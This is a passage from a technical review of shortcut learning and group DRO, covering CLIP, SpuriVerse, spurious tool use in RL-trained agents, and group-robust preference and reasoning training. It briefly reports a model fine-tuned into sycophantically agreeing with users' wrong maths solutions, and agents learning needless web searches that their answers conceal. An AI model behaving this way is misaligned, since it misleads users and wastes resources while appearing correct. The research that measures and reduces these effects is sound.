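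Low regret doesn't guarantee a good result at the next hospital. Suppose two hospitals alternate, and a model with one parameter, θ, has a loss of θ² at one and (θ − 1)² at the other. The best fixed value of θ is 0.5, and ERM approaches it as data accumulate, so its average regret goes to zero. But the loss stays near 0.25 at both hospitals, while a model fitted to either one could reach zero there. The theorems also assume a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. They assume that every test distribution is a combination of the same fixed domains, so they don't cover a hospital with a new scanner or a group whose members have changed.

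The theory and experiments together suggest two conditions under which protecting known groups carries over to a new distribution. The first is that the test distribution is a mixture of the groups used in training, as it would have been with groups based on sex and outcome. The second is that the new content resembles training examples that had the right label, as was true of seabirds in forests and of the hotel reviews on which Oren and colleagues tested their language models. Success under the second condition depends on what the network has learned, and group DRO's objective doesn't guarantee it.

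Protecting minority groups failed, or added little, when the groups left out the attribute that later misled the network, such as glasses, the second cue in UrbanCars or the patient's sex. Each of these attributes predicted the label within the protected groups, so a network could lower its worst-group loss by using it. Networks failed differently under heavier noise, which damaged the features they relied on without favouring a particular wrong label. This account is an interpretation of separate experiments, none of which varied only the link between new content and old labels. An experiment on CelebA could do so by removing the glasses from non-blond men in training as well, so that glasses no longer predicted the wrong hair colour.

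## Pretrained vision and language models, 2022 to 2026

Most networks in the experiments so far learned their task from a training set that contained a strong shortcut. Large pretrained models often do not need to train on such a set, because they have already learned from millions or billions of images and texts that show common objects in many settings. Pretraining on this scale has raised worst-group accuracy in some cases, but it has not removed the problem that group DRO addresses. Models still do poorly on some groups, and larger models do not reliably do better on them.

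### Weak groups in CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has one encoder for images and another for text, and is trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption. To classify a bird, a user can encode "photo of a landbird" and "photo of a waterbird" and choose the phrase whose output is closer to the image's. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no training examples for the task.

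CLIP did not train on the Waterbirds training set, so it can't have picked up the 95% correlation there. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) nevertheless found groups with low accuracy when it tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks. The table gives the paper's results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last two columns show results from training a small classifier on CLIP's outputs in the ordinary way, using either a linear layer or an adapter (a small two-layer network).

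| Dataset | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, worst group | Linear layer, worst group | Adapter, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2% | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 81.9% | 74.0% | 11.9% | 36.1% |
| Living17 | 86.7% | 6.0% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 69.9% | 39.1% | 51.3% | 68.8% |

The largest gap, 80.7 points, is on Living17, where the groups are kinds of animal within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes. A class name that fits some species poorly could explain that gap without any shortcut. The Waterbirds result is more relevant, and *SAGE* (2025) describes how it could arise. If most web images that match "a photo of a landbird" also show land, and their captions don't mention it, CLIP may learn to associate the phrase with the background, even though no benchmark designer built that correlation into its training data.

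On CelebA, adding a linear classifier trained on the benchmark's training set raised CLIP's average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.7% but cut its worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9%. Blond people are rare in the training set, so class imbalance probably contributed to the drop.

Zhang and Ré also trained adapters with an extra loss that pulls together images of the same class that CLIP places far apart, and pushes apart nearby images of different classes. The method needed no group labels for the training data and left CLIP unchanged. It raised worst-group accuracy 8.5 to 56.0 points above the zero-shot level on all nine benchmarks. CLIP's outputs evidently contained much of the information needed to classify the groups it had classified poorly, as ordinary networks' features did when Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer.

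### Model size and training data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models have fewer weak groups. It compared the zero-shot performance of 194 public CLIP-style models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 24 training datasets among them. CelebA tested one shortcut, gender, and UrbanCars combined two, the background and a second object. The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means two quantities put the models in the same order, and 0 means neither order predicts the other.

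| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size predicted ImageNet accuracy well but barely predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, so a developer could not rely on accuracy on the line to choose a model. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% respectively.

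Larger models seem to gain partly by making better use of context. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, but only 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between dataset size and accuracy was about the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

Large models also tend to differ from small ones in their data and design. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared smaller and larger models within 11 sets of models that differed only in size, which gave 26 pairs. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On the worst group of UrbanCars, it was better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, and averaged 4.2 points lower. On CelebA, it averaged 0.6 points lower.

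The average loss on UrbanCars comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. In the published scores, the larger model lost an average of 14.9 points in the nine pairs from these families and gained an average of 1.5 points in the other 17. The pairs also overlap, so one unusually weak model can count several times. These results are good evidence that size doesn't reliably help on UrbanCars, but not that it generally does harm. With a different set of 80 prompt templates, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is weak but no longer negligible across 194 models. The correlation with dataset size was 0.49.

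Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the quantity and quality of the training data matter more than the size of the model. The evidence for quantity is fairly consistent. For quality, they point to a 25-point difference on UrbanCars between models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But the two sets of models have different designs, and DFNDR-2B has other improvements besides filtering. DataComp-1B (filtered) and CommonPool-1B (unfiltered) make a closer comparison because they draw on the same source at the same scale. Models trained on either one average 62.0% on the worst group of UrbanCars. On CelebA, the figures are 81.1% with the filtered data and 52.7% with the unfiltered data.

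One SigLIP model reached 89.2% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA and 86.4% on that of UrbanCars without any training on either dataset. Group DRO, with group labels for every training image, reached 89.4% and 78.9% in the comparison by Joshi and colleagues. The SigLIP scores are somewhat inflated because this model was the best of 194 on the same test images. A developer without group-labelled images would also have had no good way to identify it.

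Group labels are only useful if someone has thought of the right groups. *SPELUNKA*, by Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), looks for associations that nobody has listed. They automatically caption a large set of images and extract the objects and traits the captions mention. They then rank the images by how well they match a query such as "person", and check which traits are more common among the top results than in the whole set. On a dataset of faces, the top results of one model, AIMv2, over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. Of 15 such associations they could check on a second dataset, 14 had the same direction.

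The captioning model also makes mistakes. If its captions mention a smile for a share α of smiling faces and a share β of the others, the measured excess is (α − β) times the true one. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true excess of 20 points is measured as 12, which is too small but in the right direction. This assumes that the error rates are the same for the top results as for the rest. If the top results are clearer portraits, their captions may mention more smiles because the smiles are easier to see.

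Sarridis and colleagues studied only models that match images with phrases, not chat systems, which generate answers with a language model and usually go through further training.

### Shortcuts in models that answer questions

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested models that answer questions about images. They did not choose a shortcut and build a dataset around it. They started from a strong model's mistakes and worked backwards:

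1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o judged which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain and named the likely feature. This left 1,717 questions, of which human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. If the question was about the weather, for example, both scenes might be sunny but only one would include an umbrella.
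4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all the pictures. The researchers kept a question if at least one model was at least 30 points more accurate without the feature.

This left 124 patterns. For each one, SpuriVerse contains the original image and the ten generated images with the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

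The last step is less strict than it sounds, because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a feature had no effect and each model was right on half the pictures, independently of the others, chance alone would produce a large enough difference in at least one model about 35% of the time. The categories are also broad, and include what could be ordinary mistakes of perception, such as a scarf that looks like a stuffed toy or a mannequin that looks like a person.

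Here are the scores of eight of the 15 models. The last column shows accuracy on random questions from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original images | Generated images | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
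| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 40.7%, and all 15 models did worse than that on the original images. This is partly because those images were chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong. Its 15.3% score is therefore weak evidence of how often it relies on shortcuts, and the same images may be hard for other models too. The generated images are better evidence, especially for models that weren't used in the selection, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 31 and 41 points lower on them than on random questions. Some of that gap may still reflect harder questions. Comparing accuracy on generated images with and without the feature would isolate its effect, but the main results don't include accuracy on the images without it.

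Yang and colleagues asked models to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them. This prompt raised accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

Fine-tuning helped much more. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the patterns and tested them on the fifth that they had held out, so the models had never seen the shortcuts in the test:

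| Fine-tuning data | Llama, original images | Llama, random questions | Qwen, original images | Qwen, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Random questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Generated images and random questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

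Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on new shortcuts, and in real photographs. This looks like transfer that group DRO on a single shortcut has mostly failed to produce. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and consider the whole scene.

The fine-tuned models could instead have done well on unseen patterns by learning to reject their first choice, since the answer that first seems right is wrong in every SpuriVerse question. That would also make them worse on ordinary questions, where accuracy did fall, by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues argue that it fell because the models had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. Testing the fine-tuned models on the pictures without the misleading feature would help decide between the two explanations, since a model that considers the whole scene should still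 get them right.

With the mixed training data, each model kept at least half of its gain, or 29.6 points, and lost about half as much on random questions. This is some evidence against the idea that the models only learned to reject the obvious answer, but they could still have learned to recognise questions that look like SpuriVerse's. The test also has only about 25 patterns, so one original image is worth around four points.

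The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these 15, so the scores are weak evidence about them. But models that improve on general benchmarks have not always relied less on shortcuts. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which alters the context around objects, found that the newer Qwen2.5-VL could be much more susceptible to shortcuts than the older LLaVA-NeXT, and that closed models were not clearly better than open ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found errors caused by backgrounds in two more recent small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

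One version of its remedy groups images as Waterbirds does, by whether they contain an object and whether they contain the object's usual context. Training preserves the model's answers when the object appears without the context, and makes the model less likely to report the object when only the context is present. The method reduced such errors in most tests.

### Irrelevant cues and tool use

Agents that use tools can also learn shortcuts that affect their actions more than their answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each run, they added a cue to every factual question but to none of the maths problems. The cue was a label that looked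 like a web-index entry, a tag reading "reference", or an instruction to put the answer between certain markers.

None of these cues shows whether a question needs a search. To see whether the agent had linked them to searching anyway, Yang and colleagues gave it maths problems with and without the cue. DeepMath is the source of the training problems, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems. The table shows how often the agent searched:

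| Cue in training | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Answer instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

Final answers don't always reveal this behaviour. With the web-index label, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem.

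The opposite arrangement had little effect. When Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as a notebook header, to the maths problems in training, the agent ran hardly any more unnecessary Python code on factual questions than without such training. They link this to how much the agent learned. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%, so it had little success with Python to associate with the cues.

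The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search well. The shortcut was therefore strong only when the agent learned the task and the cue already suggested the tool. That association presumably came from pretraining, since the reinforcement learning gave the agent no other reason to treat a web-index label differently from a notebook header. The evidence that learning the task matters is weaker, because it comes from one model with one run per condition, and the researchers never compared a well-learned and a poorly learned version of the same task.

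Yang and colleagues also weakened the correlation for the answer instruction. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. The exact threshold is uncertain because they did only one run at each strength.

Their remedy was to reward the choice of tool directly. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 for each unnecessary call. A correct answer with one needless search then earned 0.5 instead of 1. This reduced the effect of the cue to at most 0.3 points without lowering overall accuracy on the maths problems. The published results for the remedy cover only maths, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

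Yang and colleagues did not test group DRO. If the loss depended only on final answers, group DRO would probably not stop the needless searches, even with many maths problems that carried the cue. The agent often answers correctly after a needless search, so the loss on that group could be low while the agent kept searching.

### Group DRO in language-model training

Researchers have applied group DRO to language models, but mostly for purposes other than removing shortcuts. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use it to fit the preferences of different groups of people. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model π on pairs of responses. For each pair, let h be the log of how much more likely π makes the preferred response than the original model did, minus the same quantity for the rejected response.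 The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The robust version is

min over π of max over g of E_g[−log σ(βh)]

where E_g is the average over the pairs from group g. This is the group DRO objective with a preference loss, and the algorithm also raises the weights of groups with high losses.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B. The variant lowered the loss for the worst-off country and narrowed the differences between countries. The prompt names the group, whereas the image classifiers never received the group as an input. They note that the method has little advantage when the groups are equally large and equally difficult. Their test covers the same five countries as the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit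 extends to other countries.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort maths problems into bins by difficulty, measured by how often the model has recently solved each problem within eight attempts. They move problems between bins as the model improves. One method gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. Another keeps the weights equal but has the model make more attempts at problems whose results vary more. In theory, the best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of the variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9 and the budget is four attempts per problem on average, the first bin should get two attempts per problem and the second should get six.

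The table gives average accuracy on MATH 500, a standard set of problems, for three sizes of Qwen3. The baseline uses the same reinforcement learning with equal weights and four attempts per problem.

| Model | Baseline | Weighting by difficulty | More attempts where results vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.6% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| 4 billion | 72.1% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 8 billion | 73.5% | 76.2% | 77.9% |

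In a separate experiment, weighting by difficulty raised accuracy on the worst group of problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. These are useful gains, but Panaganti and colleagues did not design the groups to expose a shortcut. If a model solves problems by following a misleading cue that works in training, those problems stay in the easy bins and get less weight.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with two other common fine-tuning methods, but did not test group DRO. The tasks were maths, instruction-following and answering questions about documents, with spurious correlations in 10% or 90% of the data. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best in every case.

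### When no minority examples exist

Pretrained models can learn from a few exceptions to a spurious correlation. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that BERT needed about ten epochs of fine-tuning to reach its best accuracy on minority examples in MultiNLI, compared with about five for average accuracy. Group DRO can give such examples more weight, but only if the training data contains some.

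The main tool-use experiment had no minority-group examples, because every factual question had the cue and no maths problem did. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls this a complete spurious correlation. In the version of Waterbirds with a 100% correlation, both minority groups are empty, so group DRO only balances the two classes, and nothing in its objective favours the bird over the background.

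*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gets the missing information from unlabelled examples of the new distribution. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the training labels but disagree on the unlabelled examples, then uses a little extra information, such as a few labels, to choose between them. On a picture of a waterbird in a forest, one classifier might use the bird and another the trees, and the correct label would show which to keep. The paper tests this on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in which the label and the spurious feature are completely correlated in the training data. According to the paper, ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO should fail in this setting.

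In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer looks for directions in the model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept and removes them during fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, the activation h becomes h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v. Training then can't lower the loss by using that direction, so the model has to rely on other directions. The method doesn't need minority examples, but the developer has to find the right directions. If the model also represents the concept in other directions, the shortcut remains available. If the core feature shares a direction with the concept, removing that direction damages both.

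Another approach is to describe the shortcut in an instruction during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0 to 2. The test data had the opposite pattern. During training, the researchers added an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance, and they removed it at test time.

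In theory, if the instruction already accounts for the pattern, fine-tuning is less likely to make it a general habit of the model. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come just from changing the prompt between training and testing. Instructions generally worked better the more strongly they produced the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.90 in this experiment. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions without training a model on each one.

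The method can be sensitive to wording. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's solution to a maths problem was always correct. This made the model more likely to agree with wrong solutions. Telling it in training to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this effect, but "respond as if" worked much less well. The developer also has to know the shortcut to describe it, just as someone has to choose the groups for group DRO.
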